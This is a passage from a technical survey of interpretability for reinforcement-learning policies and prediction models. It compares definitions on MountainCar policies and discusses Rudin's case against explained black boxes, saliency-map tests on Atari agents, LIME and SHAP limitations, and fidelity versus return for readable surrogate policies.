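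Neither trees nor linear models are more interpretable overall. To find the smallest change that reverses a linear model's decision, a computer sorts the inputs by how strongly they support the decision and flips the strongest first. Counting the cases that lead to a decision is harder because the weights can combine in many ways, as in the knapsack problem. Counting is simple in a tree, since its leaves cover separate cases that can be added up. But the path to a decision isn't always the shortest reason for it. In the five-node tree, the path to "coast" tests whether velocity is at least 0 and whether it is at least 0.06, and the second test makes the first redundant. In a big tree, a short reason may be scattered over many branches, and finding the shortest one is hard.

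This is the most exact definition available, and the results broadly support the common belief that trees and linear models are easier to understand than networks. But it ranks families by their worst cases, so the five-node tree and the thousand-leaf tree get the same grade, and no individual policy gets its own. Barceló and colleagues use a finer analysis to separate shallow networks from deep ones. Given a further unproven assumption, they show that networks with 6 layers are more interpretable than networks with 36 on the smallest-change question, when the weights have limited precision.

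The questions in the table are all about single decisions, and the models have only yes-or-no inputs and outputs. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) extends the approach to questions about a model's overall logic, for the same three kinds of model. Barceló and colleagues don't claim to have found the right notion of interpretability, and say that most definitions involve humans in a subjective way.

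### What the inputs mean

All four MountainCar policies take inputs that are easy to understand, position and velocity, but many agents receive less clear inputs. *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* therefore proposes judging three parts of a system separately: the inputs and their processing, the models of how the environment changes and of what is preferable (usually the reward), and the decision-making itself. According to the survey, applying Lipton's definitions to a whole system is uninformative because every part would have to be simple at once. Judged part by part, a system might have obscure inputs but a reward and a policy that people can simulate.

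*ReShap*, which produces readable policies for video games, shows why this matters. For Ms. Pac-Man, a neural network condenses four stacked images of 84 by 84 pixels (28,224 numbers) into 16 features. The method then fits a decision tree or a linear model to those features. A branch of such a tree might be "if feature 7 is above 0.3 and feature 12 is below 1.1, move left" (the numbers are invented).

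Given the 16 values, anyone can follow this branch in seconds, but they can't tell whether feature 7 has to do with a ghost, a pellet, the corner of the maze, or a mixture that has no name. The tree is simulatable but not decomposable, since Lipton says explicitly that anonymous features rule out decomposability. Whether the policy is simulatable also depends on where it begins, because a reader who starts from the pixels on the screen has to work through the neural network before reaching the tree. *ReShap* visualizes its features, which may help people guess their meaning, but a reader who guesses wrong will misread every branch that uses the feature.

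The usual remedy is to give the policy inputs that people already have words for. Kohler and colleagues used a version of the Atari games that provides objects instead of pixels as input. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) converts the raw state into concepts that people understand and builds programs from them, with a maximum depth of four because large programs are hard to understand. But if a neural network has to find the objects in the image, a reader who can follow the policy's rules still has to trust the network to locate the objects correctly.

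Adjusting familiar inputs before a model uses them can also make them unfamiliar. *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* (Bearth, Lechner and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes **model interpretability**, which concerns the model's structure, from **variable interpretability**, which concerns the variables it uses. The paper studies policies that assign unemployed people in Switzerland to training programmes, where a "policy" is a decision rule that runs once per person. To make the assignments independent of attributes such as gender, the researchers first adjust the other variables, then learn a small tree from the adjusted values.

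The adjustment takes a person's rank within their own group and replaces their value with the one at the same rank in the whole population. Suppose the tree tests whether adjusted earnings exceed 50,000 francs, the 60th percentile overall. This threshold means little to a caseworker because it doesn't refer to actual earnings. Bearth and colleagues solve this by converting it back to actual earnings for each group. If the 60th percentile is 44,000 for women and 55,000 for men, the rule becomes "more than 44,000 for women, more than 55,000 for men". Readers can now understand the variable. They can also see that the rule treats a woman and a man with the same earnings differently, which the adjusted version also did but less visibly.

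In *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) distinguish "interpretability", which means understanding a model's structure, from "explainability", which means connecting that structure to what people know about the domain. (*A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* uses "explainability" differently.) Their examples include simple formulas for the density of dark matter around galaxies. Physicists know how each parameter changes the density curve, but not why the curve has that shape.

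The two small MountainCar policies differ in this way. The equations of motion explain the threshold of 0.06 in the five-node tree, because a car needs a speed of about 0.058 at the bottom of the valley to reach the flag with its engine off. The 30.830 in the linear rule came out of the regression, and there is no comparable reason for it.

### One action, the whole rule and what follows from it

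Each action an agent takes changes the situation in which it acts next, so there is more to understand about an agent than about a single prediction. Saulières sorts explanations by whether they concern a single action, a particular sequence of interactions or the whole policy, and puts readable policies in the last group because each action can be explained from the policy. This is right, but the policy alone is not enough to work out what the agent will bring about over hundreds of steps.

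The shortest possible policy for the car, "always push right", meets nearly every definition so far. The flag is on the right, but the engine is too weak for the slope, so a car that starts from the usual positions rocks back and forth around −0.39 and never gets past about −0.15. Every episode runs to the limit of 200 steps. If the engine were three times as strong, the same policy would take the car straight up to the flag. A reader who doesn't know the engine's strength cannot tell from the policy whether the car will reach the flag.

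Even with the equations, a person working through an episode of 103 steps by hand would need 618 multiplications to find the linear rule's actions, or up to 1,030 comparisons for a balanced thousand-leaf tree. They would also have to compute the car's next position and velocity after every step, and would learn only what happens from one starting point. If simulatability means being able to work out a single action by hand, a policy can be simulatable even when people need a computer to work out its long-run behaviour.

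This is a good reason to consider the survey's second part as well, the models of the environment and the reward. MountainCar's environment can be written in two lines of arithmetic, but the sepsis policy acts on the human body, and even a readable table of doses would leave doctors unsure what would happen to a patient treated with it for three days.

### The definitions side by side

The table applies each definition to the four policies. All four have the same inputs and environment, which favors the two harder cases.

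| Definition | Linear rule | Five-node tree | Thousand-leaf tree | Tiny network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulatable: total size | Yes, 9 numbers | Yes, 2 tests | No, 999 tests | Yes, with patience: 15 numbers |
| Simulatable: steps per action | Yes, 6 multiplications | Yes, 1 or 2 tests | Yes, about 10 tests if balanced | Yes, 10 multiplications |
| Decomposable | Partly: only differences between scores have a meaning | Yes | Test by test | Inputs yes, hidden units usually not |
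| Algorithmically transparent | The final regression is, the network it imitates is not | Yes, if an exact search found the best tree | Unlikely, as exact search becomes too slow | No |
| Presentable to a human | As a formula or a map | To almost anyone | One path at a time, or as a map | As a map |
| Form constrained to suit the domain | Yes | Yes | Only if designers add constraints | Only if designers add constraints |
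| Set questions with fast answers, for the family | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | None |
| Inputs, environment and decisions, judged separately | All clear | All clear | Decisions clear one at a time | Decisions partly clear |
| Model and variable interpretability | Both | Both | Variables only | Variables, and the model in part |
| Structure and link to domain knowledge | Structure clear, numbers partly unexplained | Both clear | Neither, taken as a whole | Structure clear with effort, link doubtful |

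Only the five-node tree does well under almost every definition. The verdicts differ most for the thousand-leaf tree, where a single action is easy to follow but the whole tree is nearly impossible to read. Decision trees as a family still get the same grade as the linear family on the set questions. Anyone who calls a policy interpretable "because it is a decision tree" is relying on the general reputation of decision trees.

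The thousand leaves may also describe simple behaviour. A tree whose tests look at one input at a time can only divide the map into rectangles, so to imitate the linear rule it has to approximate the slanted switching lines with staircases of tiny steps. A reader would recognize the lines at once on the map, but would probably never notice them in the 40-page printout. So a policy is sometimes long because the designer chose the wrong form for it, not because the behaviour is complicated.

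The tiny network has the opposite problem. It is smaller than the big tree, but a reader who has worked through all 15 numbers may still be unable to say what a hidden unit stands for. Kohler and colleagues report that there is no consensus on whether people find a network or a tree easier to read. That seems right at this scale, and the answer would depend a lot on the particular network and tree.

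### A property of the model or of its reader?

Most of the definitions make interpretability depend on who is interpreting the model. *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* holds that interpretability is inseparable from the observer and the context, and that an end user, an engineer and a legislator may find quite different things intelligible. Gambhir and colleagues let the designer or user decide what they can interpret. Rudin's phrase "useful to someone" doesn't specify who. Only Barceló and colleagues define interpretability without referring to an observer.

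A standard for interpretability can depend on the reader and still rule policies out, because readers differ much less than policies do. The big MountainCar network has about 7,500 times as many numbers as the linear rule, and no amount of expertise makes up for that, so a vendor couldn't meet the standard just by finding an engineer who says the network makes sense. The reader matters more for policies in between. A control engineer will see the switching line in the nine numbers straight away, while a passenger may get nothing from them but understand the five-node tree.

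So it seems best to treat interpretability as a relation between a policy, a reader and a question. Researchers can count properties of the policy alone, such as the number of leaves or the steps per action, but they need to test whether these counts predict what people understand. A claim that a policy is interpretable is vague unless it specifies the reader, the inputs they are assumed to understand, the time they have and what they are supposed to find out.

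The choice of definition should depend on what the person examining the policy wants to find out. Someone looking for faults, like the doctors who spotted the asthma rule, needs decomposability and meaningful variables more than a short policy. For an investigator asking why the agent took one logged action, it is enough that each action takes few steps to work out, so the thousand-leaf tree would serve them well. A person contesting a decision needs the smallest change to the input that would have altered it, or the smallest sufficient reason for it. Barceló and colleagues show which kinds of model let a computer find these reliably, but someone still has to check that the answer is meaningful to the person who receives it.

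Miller's and Cowan's limits are most relevant for a supervisor who has only seconds and so needs a handful of familiar items. If the agent keeps retraining, its owner also has reason to care about algorithmic transparency, because the policy someone read last month may no longer be in use. Human readers matter less for proofs of safety than the other definitions suggest, because a computer can check even 999 tests. But the computer needs an exact model of the environment, and no definition based only on the policy would reveal that this model was missing.

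## Choosing between a transparent policy and an explained black box

An organisation with a neural network that performs well can keep it and add a tool that explains it. Rudin argues against this when the stakes are high, and recommends starting with models that people can read. The argument is partly that readable models are often just as accurate, which is a separate empirical question, and partly about the explanations and the people who have to use them. Most of Rudin's examples are single predictions, such as whether someone will be arrested again, so parts of the argument need adjusting for agents.

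### Must an explanation be wrong?

Rudin argues that explanations of a black box "must be wrong". If an explanation agreed with the black box everywhere, it would equal the black box, and nobody would need the original any more. So an explanation of a model that people can't read must be inaccurate somewhere, and its readers usually don't know where.

This argument is convincing for surrogates. An owner might keep the big MountainCar network because it performs better than its surrogate, but any advantage comes from the states where the two choose different actions, and in those states the surrogate misdescribes the network.

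But a statement can be true of a model without describing all of it. For example, the nine-number policy never pushes left while the car is rolling right at 0.04 or faster, which is exactly true but leaves out much of the policy. A computer could check the same statement against the network with 67,331 numbers, and if it held, it would be perfectly faithful even though the network is a black box. Similarly, in Rudin's loan example, the one condition that held is a complete reason for the refusal.

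Some post-hoc methods are designed to be exact in this limited way. *STACHE* (2025) explains policies in discrete environments, where the possible states can be listed. It needs no access to the policy's internals, and it describes concrete alternative states instead of giving each input an approximate importance score. For instance, if a robot on a grid turned left, the method can run the policy in each neighbouring state and report exactly which ones would have made the robot turn right.

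An explanation can be faithful to a black box without replicating it, as long as it makes narrower claims about the black box's behavior. The drawback is that readers get answers only to the questions they ask. That may be enough for an applicant who wants to know why a loan was refused. An engineer looking for a fault that nobody has imagined yet doesn't know what to ask, and would be better off seeing the whole policy.

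### The same outputs from different inputs

A surrogate can also match a black box's outputs while using different inputs. In MountainCar, the velocity equals the distance the car moved in the last step, except when it hits the left-hand wall. If a network uses the velocity, a surrogate could use the last two positions instead and match the network on practically every test run. But if the velocity sensor sticks at zero, the network acts as if the car were standing still, while the surrogate still predicts the actions the network would take with a working sensor. An engineer who trusted the surrogate would wrongly rule out the sensor as the cause of the network's changed behavior.

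Rudin's main example is the dispute over COMPAS, a tool courts use to predict new arrests. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that this model depended on race even after accounting for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of depending on race in the same way. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, and may depend on race only through race's correlation with age and criminal history.

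A linear surrogate can add points for being black even if COMPAS never received anyone's race. Suppose COMPAS scores fall steeply between the ages of 20 and 30 and hardly at all afterwards. A straight line can't follow that curve, so it gives the youngest people scores that are too low. If a larger share of black defendants are very young, adding points for being black can improve the surrogate's fit.

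This shows that the surrogate was not enough to determine which inputs COMPAS uses. It does not show that COMPAS is fair, since a tool can disadvantage a group through criminal history alone. Rudin thinks COMPAS would count as interpretable if its owner published it, so the obstacle in this case is secrecy rather than complexity.

Rudin's three-rule alternative predicts an arrest within two years if a person is

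- male and aged 18 to 20,
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or
- of any age with more than three prior offences.

Otherwise it predicts no arrest. On data from Broward County in Florida, its error rates are similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. The list comes from CORELS, short for Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists, an algorithm that finds the list with the lowest value of

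share of wrong predictions + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, each additional rule has to remove at least one percentage point of error. CORELS took under a minute to find the best list for these data, without trying every possible list.

CORELS fitted the three rules to arrests, not to COMPAS scores, so they don't explain COMPAS. But they do make the argument about fairness more concrete, because both sides would be arguing about the rules that make the predictions. A critic can see that the list ignores race, uses sex, and predicts an arrest for every man under 21, including those with no prior offences. Race may still matter indirectly, since age and criminal history correlate with it in all the datasets Rudin has used.

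### Extra facts and long forms

People who use a prediction often have information that the model doesn't use. COMPAS does not take into account how serious the current crime is, and judges are supposed to combine that with the COMPAS score themselves. Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this.

A readable model makes it easier for people to combine its estimate with what they know. Rudin describes a scoring system that adds points for previous arrests and for being 18 to 24, and subtracts one point for being 40 or older. A score of 0 means a 26.9% chance of arrest within three years, a score of 1 means 50.0%, and a score of 2 means 73.1%. A judge can see whether the system already includes a worrying fact. If it doesn't, the judge can see that treating the fact as one extra point would raise the risk from 26.9% to 50.0% for someone with a score of 0, but still has to guess how many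 points the fact deserves.

A plain list of an agent's inputs is enough to show that a fact is missing. A readable policy also shows how much each input counts, which matters when the operator wants to correct the agent's choice and not just distrust it.

Long forms also invite mistakes. Rudin reports that typing errors seem to be common in COMPAS forms and sometimes affect bail decisions. If each of 130 entries has a 1% chance of being wrong, and errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is

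1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 0.73

so about 73% of forms contain a mistake. With only age, sex and prior offences to fill in, the figure is 3%. Many mistakes on a long form won't change the result, though, and a mistake in one of three entries is more likely to.

This argument favors using few inputs, which a model can do without being transparent. The big MountainCar network has only two, while a readable sum of 130 terms would need as long a form as COMPAS does. The argument also applies less directly to agents, because they get most of their inputs from sensors, whose errors are often not independent. For example, a dirty camera can spoil thousands of pixels at once.

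### What heatmaps show about agents

Rudin's last complaint is that an accurate explanation can still leave out too much to be useful. For example, a saliency map is a heatmap of the parts of an image that most affect a model's output, but it doesn't show what the model does with them. For a photograph of a Siberian husky, the maps of the evidence for "husky" and for "transverse flute" both highlight the dog and look almost the same.

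Saliency maps are also a popular way to explain agents that play video games. In a common version, a program blurs one region of the screen at a time and measures how much the policy changes. *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024) gives the importance of a region as proportional to the average of

‖π(s) − π(s′)‖

where π(s) is the list of action probabilities for the original screen and s′ is a copy with that region altered. The paper points out that altering one region at a time misses joint effects. If a ball and its shadow give the agent the same information, blurring either one alone may change nothing, and the map would show both as unimportant.

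In the influential early paper *Visualizing And Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus and colleagues (2017) used saliency maps to study what strong agents attend to and whether they act for the right reasons. They reported that the maps helped non-experts reason about the agents.

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, checked how researchers were using saliency maps. Among 90 papers, they found 11 that used the maps to support a total of 46 claims about agents. Forty of the claims were explanations of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with any further experiment. Some were impossible to test, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

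They then tested three explanations of their own, using a version of the games that let them move objects. Moving a brick produces a normal screen from a slightly different game, unlike blurring pixels, which produces screens the game would never show.

The first test used Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Agents sometimes clear a narrow tunnel through the wall of bricks, and a saliency map for one frame was bright at the tunnel, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the bright spot should follow the tunnel. But when the researchers shifted the bricks sideways, the spot faded for shifts in one direction and grew stronger for shifts in the other, and mirroring the whole scene didn't produce a mirrored map.

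The other two tests used Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man. The displayed score was often as bright on the saliency map as the player's figure, so perhaps the agent used the score to track its place in a memorised route. The researchers froze the score, made it count down, reset it every few steps or replaced it with random numbers. Every change altered how much reward the agent collected, usually because it died early, but the score's brightness varied over time in almost the same way as before. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in brightness was at most 0.27.

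Finally, enemies seemed brighter when they were close, as if the agent were watching for danger. Over 1,000 frames, brightness was weakly correlated with closeness for two of the five enemies, but the correlation disappeared when the researchers moved the enemies closer or farther away themselves.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are good for suggesting hypotheses but can't establish them. Their results support that, though they don't show that the maps were false. In the score test, the map correctly indicated that the agent's play depended on the score, which few people would have thought to check without it, but it didn't show how the agent used the score. In Breakout, the agent may have learned about tunnels in only one place. If so, the map would be accurate, and people would have been wrong to generalize from it. The tests also covered only two games and one kind of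 agent.

Saliency maps can also be misleading for value-based agents. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps For Explaining Atari Agents* points out that a DQN's output for each action includes both how good the situation is and how good the action is. In MountainCar, being close to the flag might raise the scores for all three actions equally. A map based on those scores would then mark position as important even where it doesn't affect which action the agent chooses.

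For a more recent paper, *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained agents to play Ms. Pac-Man with four different rewards. One agent earned points for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, and one for staying alive. The fourth lost points for every step it survived, so it learned to die quickly. A hundred people saw explanations of the agents' decisions and tried to pick the right goal, which they would have done 25% of the time by guessing.

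| What people saw | Correct | Correct when "very confident" |
|---|---|---|
| A video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% | 60.3% |
| The rewards it expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 35.5% |
| A sentence describing its next action | 28.7% | 20.8% |
| A saliency map | 22.5% | 24.4% |

With the saliency map, the most popular answer was wrong for all four goals. People shown the forecast of rewards did better than chance, mainly because the agent whose goal was to die was the only one whose predicted rewards were negative. People's ratings of how well they understood an explanation were almost unrelated to how well they did.

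The comparison is slightly unfair to the saliency map, which covers a single moment, because the question was about a long-term goal. The participants were members of the public who spent about 14 minutes on 16 questions, and several said they were confused. None of them read a transparent policy, so the study can't show that one would have helped more. But it gives a good reason not to judge an explanation by asking users whether they found it clear. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) had already warned in a survey of explainable reinforcement learning that plausible explanations unconnected to the agent's actual decision process can create unfounded trust.

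Some researchers still think saliency can become a reliable way to measure agents' attention. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses it to track attention during training, and cites earlier work in which agents' attention gradually came to resemble human gaze as their play improved. Such measurements avoid speculative interpretations of single frames, but because they describe trends, they do little to explain why an agent acted as it did at a particular moment.

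It would help to test explanation methods on a complicated system whose workings people already know. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (Maier, Bayer and Krauss, 2026) provides one, a software recreation of the Atari 2600 console. Its two versions match the standard emulator in every pixel on all 64 supported games and supply the gradients that many explanation methods need. So far, the work has only shown that such methods can run on the console. Testing them there also wouldn't directly verify explanations of agents, because a network trained to play on a fully understood console is still a black box.

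### LIME, SHAP and what importance scores can't tell

When the inputs are named quantities such as income or velocity, the usual post-hoc methods are LIME and SHAP. LIME makes many altered copies of an input, runs the model on them, and fits a simple linear model g to the results. It looks for the g that minimises

Σ w(x′) × [f(x′) − g(x′)]² + complexity of g

where f is the black box, x′ is an altered copy and w(x′) gives more weight to copies close to the original. The weights in g become the explanation. A common version of SHAP solves a similar problem, with w chosen so that the results approximate Shapley values.

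Exact Shapley values are rarely practical to compute. For an agent with 48 inputs, like the one for sepsis, the calculation must cover 2⁴⁸ (about 281 trillion) ways to hide some inputs and reveal the others. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, present a faster approximation that can also track changes in the agent's behaviour. This makes the method usable but adds another possible source of error.

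Researchers working on ordinary prediction models have found three problems with these scores. One is that a developer can deliberately make them misleading. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built classifiers that discriminated by race or sex while their LIME and SHAP explanations mostly looked harmless. They found LIME easier to fool than SHAP. An auditor therefore shouldn't accept such explanations as proof of fairness from a company with a motive to hide discrimination.

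Explanation methods also disagree about which inputs matter. In interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of the data scientists interviewed said they ran into this in their daily work. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) notes that practitioners have little evidence about which method to trust when this happens, and proposes training models so that the methods agree more. That would reduce confusion, but methods that agree can still be wrong about which inputs matter.

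The third is a mathematical limit. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, study methods with two properties that SHAP and another popular method, Integrated Gradients, both have. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output over a set of comparison cases:

φ₁ + φ₂ + … = f(x) − average of f

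An attribution method is linear if, for any model that is a sum of single-input functions, it gives each input the same score it would give if that input's function were the whole model.

A score with these properties may not show how changing an input would affect the output. Suppose a lender's model uses only savings, and gives an applicant a 70% chance of approval when the average is 50%. Completeness requires the score for savings to be 0.2, whether slightly higher savings would raise or lower the applicant's chance. The applicant therefore can't use the score to decide whether saving more would help.

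The theorem extends this to models with many inputs. Suppose a user wants to distinguish between two ways a model might respond when one input changes within some range, for example by rising or by falling. Any test that relies only on complete and linear scores satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the chance that the test detects the second kind of response, and specificity is the chance that it correctly reports the first. Both are worst-case figures across all the models considered. A coin toss achieves 50% on each, and no such test can exceed 50% on one without falling below 50% on the other. The result requires that the family of models be flexible enough to include certain functions made of straight pieces, as ordinary neural networks are, and that the comparison cases lie outside the range the user is asking about.

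A worst-case result might not matter for the networks people train in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues retrained ten networks on each of several real datasets. They tested how well explanation methods identify which way an input should move to raise the output, and whether the output is sensitive to that input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing. Simpler local methods, including LIME, sometimes did better on tabular data, but on images every method did about as well as chance. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a related result for very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs, and shows that scoring whole groups of inputs can succeed where scoring each input separately fails.

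The theorem still allows some explanations of black boxes. The gradient, the rate at which the output changes with one input, reliably shows the effect of sufficiently small changes to that input. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on an exact question and then running the model many times to answer it. To find out whether the MountainCar network would still push right at a slightly lower speed, an engineer can enter that speed and check the output.

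### The case for explaining black boxes

Science relies on inaccurate accounts, although Rudin's argument can make them sound worthless. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, compare surrogates to Newtonian physics, which engineers use every day even though it fails at very high precision on very large or very small scales. This does no harm because engineers know where it fails. A surrogate could be useful in the same way if its users knew where it was reliable, where it failed and where nobody had checked. Mittelstadt and colleagues say that people who built surrogates generally didn't test or describe these limits.

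For example, "push the way you are rolling" poorly summarizes the nine-number policy near standstill, but above a speed of 0.04 the policy never pushes against the direction of travel. If the summary says it applies only above that speed, people can rely on it as a rough rule for a stated purpose.

Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, also accept that simplified accounts can be valuable without being fully accurate. They focus on scientists who explain a model to learn about the world. Even a perfect explanation of a perfectly predictive model shows only how the model works. Nature may work differently, so the explanation provides hypotheses that need outside evidence.

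Transparent models have the same limit. The asthma rule was easy to read and fitted the records, but it was wrong about how asthma affects patients. Someone approving an agent, however, needs to understand the agent itself, so a faithful account of it is still useful.

Post-hoc methods can also find faults. Rudin mentions a neural network for X-rays that picked up on the word "portable" in the image, which indicates the type of machine rather than the patient's condition. Rudin acknowledges that even a post-hoc explanation would have exposed this. To help find such a fault, an explanation only has to be good enough to make someone investigate.

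People who want to contest a decision may have little use for a complete model. Mittelstadt and colleagues draw on research in philosophy and psychology suggesting that people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else. A good answer is selective and lets them ask more questions. For example, a bank can tell an applicant "You would have got the loan with $1,000 less debt" without revealing its model.

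Rudin objects that there are usually several such answers, and that the applicant should get the one that is easiest for them to act on. Paying off $5,000 of debt may be easier than finding a better-paid job for one person but harder for another. The bank doesn't know which is easier for a given applicant, and the applicant may find out only by trying. The same difficulty would arise with a readable model unless the applicant could explore the model themselves.

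Leonelli (2026) objects in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* that someone who challenges a LIME or SHAP explanation is challenging an approximation rather than the model. That seems right for LIME's fitted model. It doesn't apply to the statement about $1,000 of debt, because anyone with access to the model can enter the lower debt and see whether the decision changes. This is harder with an agent because a different action also leads to different situations afterwards. An investigator can check whether a car would have braked for a pedestrian two metres closer, but needs a simulator to find out what would have happened next.

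Transparency can also make a model less profitable for its owner. A company can't easily charge for each prediction from a model with three rules, because customers can copy the rules and apply them themselves. BreezoMeter, whose air-quality forecasts Google used during the California wildfires of 2018, rated the air as good when other models showed it was dangerous. Rudin cites this error as an argument against secret models, but grants that the company might never have developed its technology if it had been required to publish it.

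Rudin suggests forbidding black boxes in some high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. A milder rule would only require sellers of black boxes to report how well interpretable models do on the same task. Rudin admits that the stricter rule could discourage companies from doing useful work if governments applied it too widely.

Another worry is that people will exploit a model they can read. According to Rudin, this usually means that the model was badly designed, because improving a credit score ought to require becoming a better borrower. That answer works when the people being judged can improve what the model is meant to measure, but it doesn't work for a security robot. An intruder who knows the patrol rule can wait for the robot to pass, and there is no better behaviour for the rule to encourage. However, a policy can be readable without being public.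 The robot's owner could show the rule to a regulator and keep it from everyone else, and a company could protect a trade secret in the same way.

### When each route is the better choice

A transparent policy is the better choice when someone has to find faults that nobody has thought of, or needs to know what the agent will do in untested states. It also suits work in which people regularly add their own knowledge to the agent's recommendation. This assumes that the inputs are meaningful to the reader and that a readable policy performs well enough. Rudin's milder proposal is a sensible way to check its performance. A seller who says that only a black box will do should be able to show the results of a serious attempt at a readable policy.

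Explaining a black box makes more sense when the question is narrow and a computer can check the answer by running the model, as with "would it have braked if the pedestrian had been closer?" Explanations are also useful to engineers who treat them as hypotheses and test them in a simulator, as Atrey and colleagues did. Sometimes a transparent policy isn't a real option. Leonelli argues that large language models have become part of the infrastructure in many fields, and that a decision tree can't replace them.

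A heatmap, a list of importance scores or a surrogate with unknown limits is not enough to justify approving a high-stakes agent, particularly if the seller produced it. An owner who has only explanations like these has to rely on thorough testing or restrict the agent to situations where mistakes do little harm. If neither is possible, it is safer not to use the agent.

Some agents need both approaches. A delivery robot might use a neural network to find pedestrians in its camera images and a short, readable rule to decide when to brake. Engineers can read the rule. For the network, they could use saliency maps to look for signs that it relies on a suspicious cue, such as bright clothing, and then check whether it does by changing the clothes in the test scenes.

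## Obtaining a readable policy

Designers who want a readable model of an agent must first decide whether the model will choose the agent's actions or only describe the policy that does. That decision determines which mistakes matter, which states to learn from, and whether it is desirable for the model to outperform the original policy.

### Replacing the network or describing it

In the 1990s, researchers who extracted rules from neural networks judged the rules by fidelity (agreement with the network) and accuracy (how often they gave the right answer). Zhi-Hua Zhou pointed out in 2004 that these goals conflict. *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box* (Bewley, 2020) restates the argument and extends it to agents.

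Let W(x) be the readable model's output for an input x, B(x) the black box's output and h(x) the right answer. In the simplest version, ℓ is 0 if two outputs are the same and 1 if they differ. Then

fidelity = 1 − average of ℓ(W(x), B(x))

accuracy = 1 − average of ℓ(W(x), h(x))

Suppose a network is right on 90 of 100 inputs. Rules that copy it perfectly have 100% fidelity but 90% accuracy, while rules that are always right have 100% accuracy but 90% fidelity. On the ten inputs the network gets wrong, no rule can match both the network and the correct answer.

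Zhou thought that no realistic application calls for a compromise between accuracy and fidelity to the network. People who plan to use the rules should want accuracy, and can discard the network once it has helped them find good rules. Those who plan to keep the network should want rules that reproduce even its mistakes, because rules that do better than the network hide its faults.

An agent's actions can't be checked against a list of right answers, since different actions can lead to equally good results. Bewley therefore replaces accuracy with the return that the readable policy earns when it controls the agent. A readable policy can match the black box's return and still have low fidelity. For example, two MountainCar policies could both need 103 steps even though one starts by swinging left and the other right. If the black box performs very badly, a good replacement will disagree with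 it in most of the states that matter.

### Fidelity on which states?

A fidelity score also depends on the states used to compute it. Bewley distinguishes three versions:

- F_B uses the states that the black box reaches when it controls the agent.
- F_W uses the states that the readable policy reaches when it is in control.
- F_interesting uses selected states, such as those where a mistake would be costly.

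If a network always keeps a car within 20 centimetres of the middle of its lane, a tree could score almost 100% on F_B without learning what to do a metre off centre. The tree would describe the network's normal driving well but would be dangerous to use for driving, because one error could take the car into states missing from the tree's training examples.

Small rates of disagreement add up over an episode. If two policies agree 99% of the time, and departures are independent, the share of 200-step episodes with at least one departure is

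1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

or about 87%. At 99.9% agreement it is still 18%.

In practice, a tree's departures from the network are rarely independent. If a tree disagrees with the network only at the braking point before one corner, and every 200-step episode passes that point once, it agrees on 99.5% of steps but departs from the network in every episode. Another tree might disagree throughout one episode in a hundred, perhaps when it snows, and match the network in the other 99. It agrees on only 99% of steps, even though it departs in far fewer episodes. Anyone quoting a fidelity score should therefore also report how many episodes contain a departure.

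Some departures from the original policy do no harm. If the car in MountainCar coasts for one step instead of pushing right, it will be only about 0.01 units behind ten steps later, on a track 1.8 units long. But a driver on a real mountain road could die after one wrong turn of the wheel.

Bewley describes earlier work in which researchers fitted trees to several driving policies, using the states those policies visited. The largest trees agreed with the original policies on more than 99.9% of unseen test states. Yet when the trees controlled the car, medium-sized ones were about twice as good at avoiding crashes as the largest. Bewley takes this as evidence that fidelity and performance don't correspond, but doesn't say what caused the crashes. Perhaps the largest trees fitted fine details of the routes the original policies took, while the medium trees' coarser rules worked better once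 the car left those routes.

Another way to compare two policies is by how often they visit each state and take each action there. If these frequencies match exactly, the policies behave identically in every state they visit, so they have the same return and perfect fidelity on those states. But a small tree can seldom match them exactly, and a closer match doesn't always improve fidelity or return.

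### Forms a readable policy can take

Decision trees are the most common form of readable policy in Saulières's survey, used in 10 of the 54 works that learn a readable policy directly and 17 of the 34 that fit a surrogate. The figure of 54 is somewhat too high, since 12 of those works did not aim at interpretability, according to the survey.

An oblique tree tests weighted sums of inputs instead of single inputs, so one test can represent the slanted switching line of the nine-number MountainCar policy. An ordinary tree has to approximate that line with a staircase. However, each oblique test is harder to read. One oblique tree in the survey has 1.1% as many parameters as the network it imitates, but for a network the size of the MountainCar one, that would still be about 740 numbers.

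Unlike linear rules such as the nine-number policy, formulas can multiply inputs together or take their square roots. They suit agents that choose an amount, such as a steering angle. Researchers often find them with genetic programming, which starts with random formulas, keeps those with the highest returns, and repeatedly alters and recombines them.

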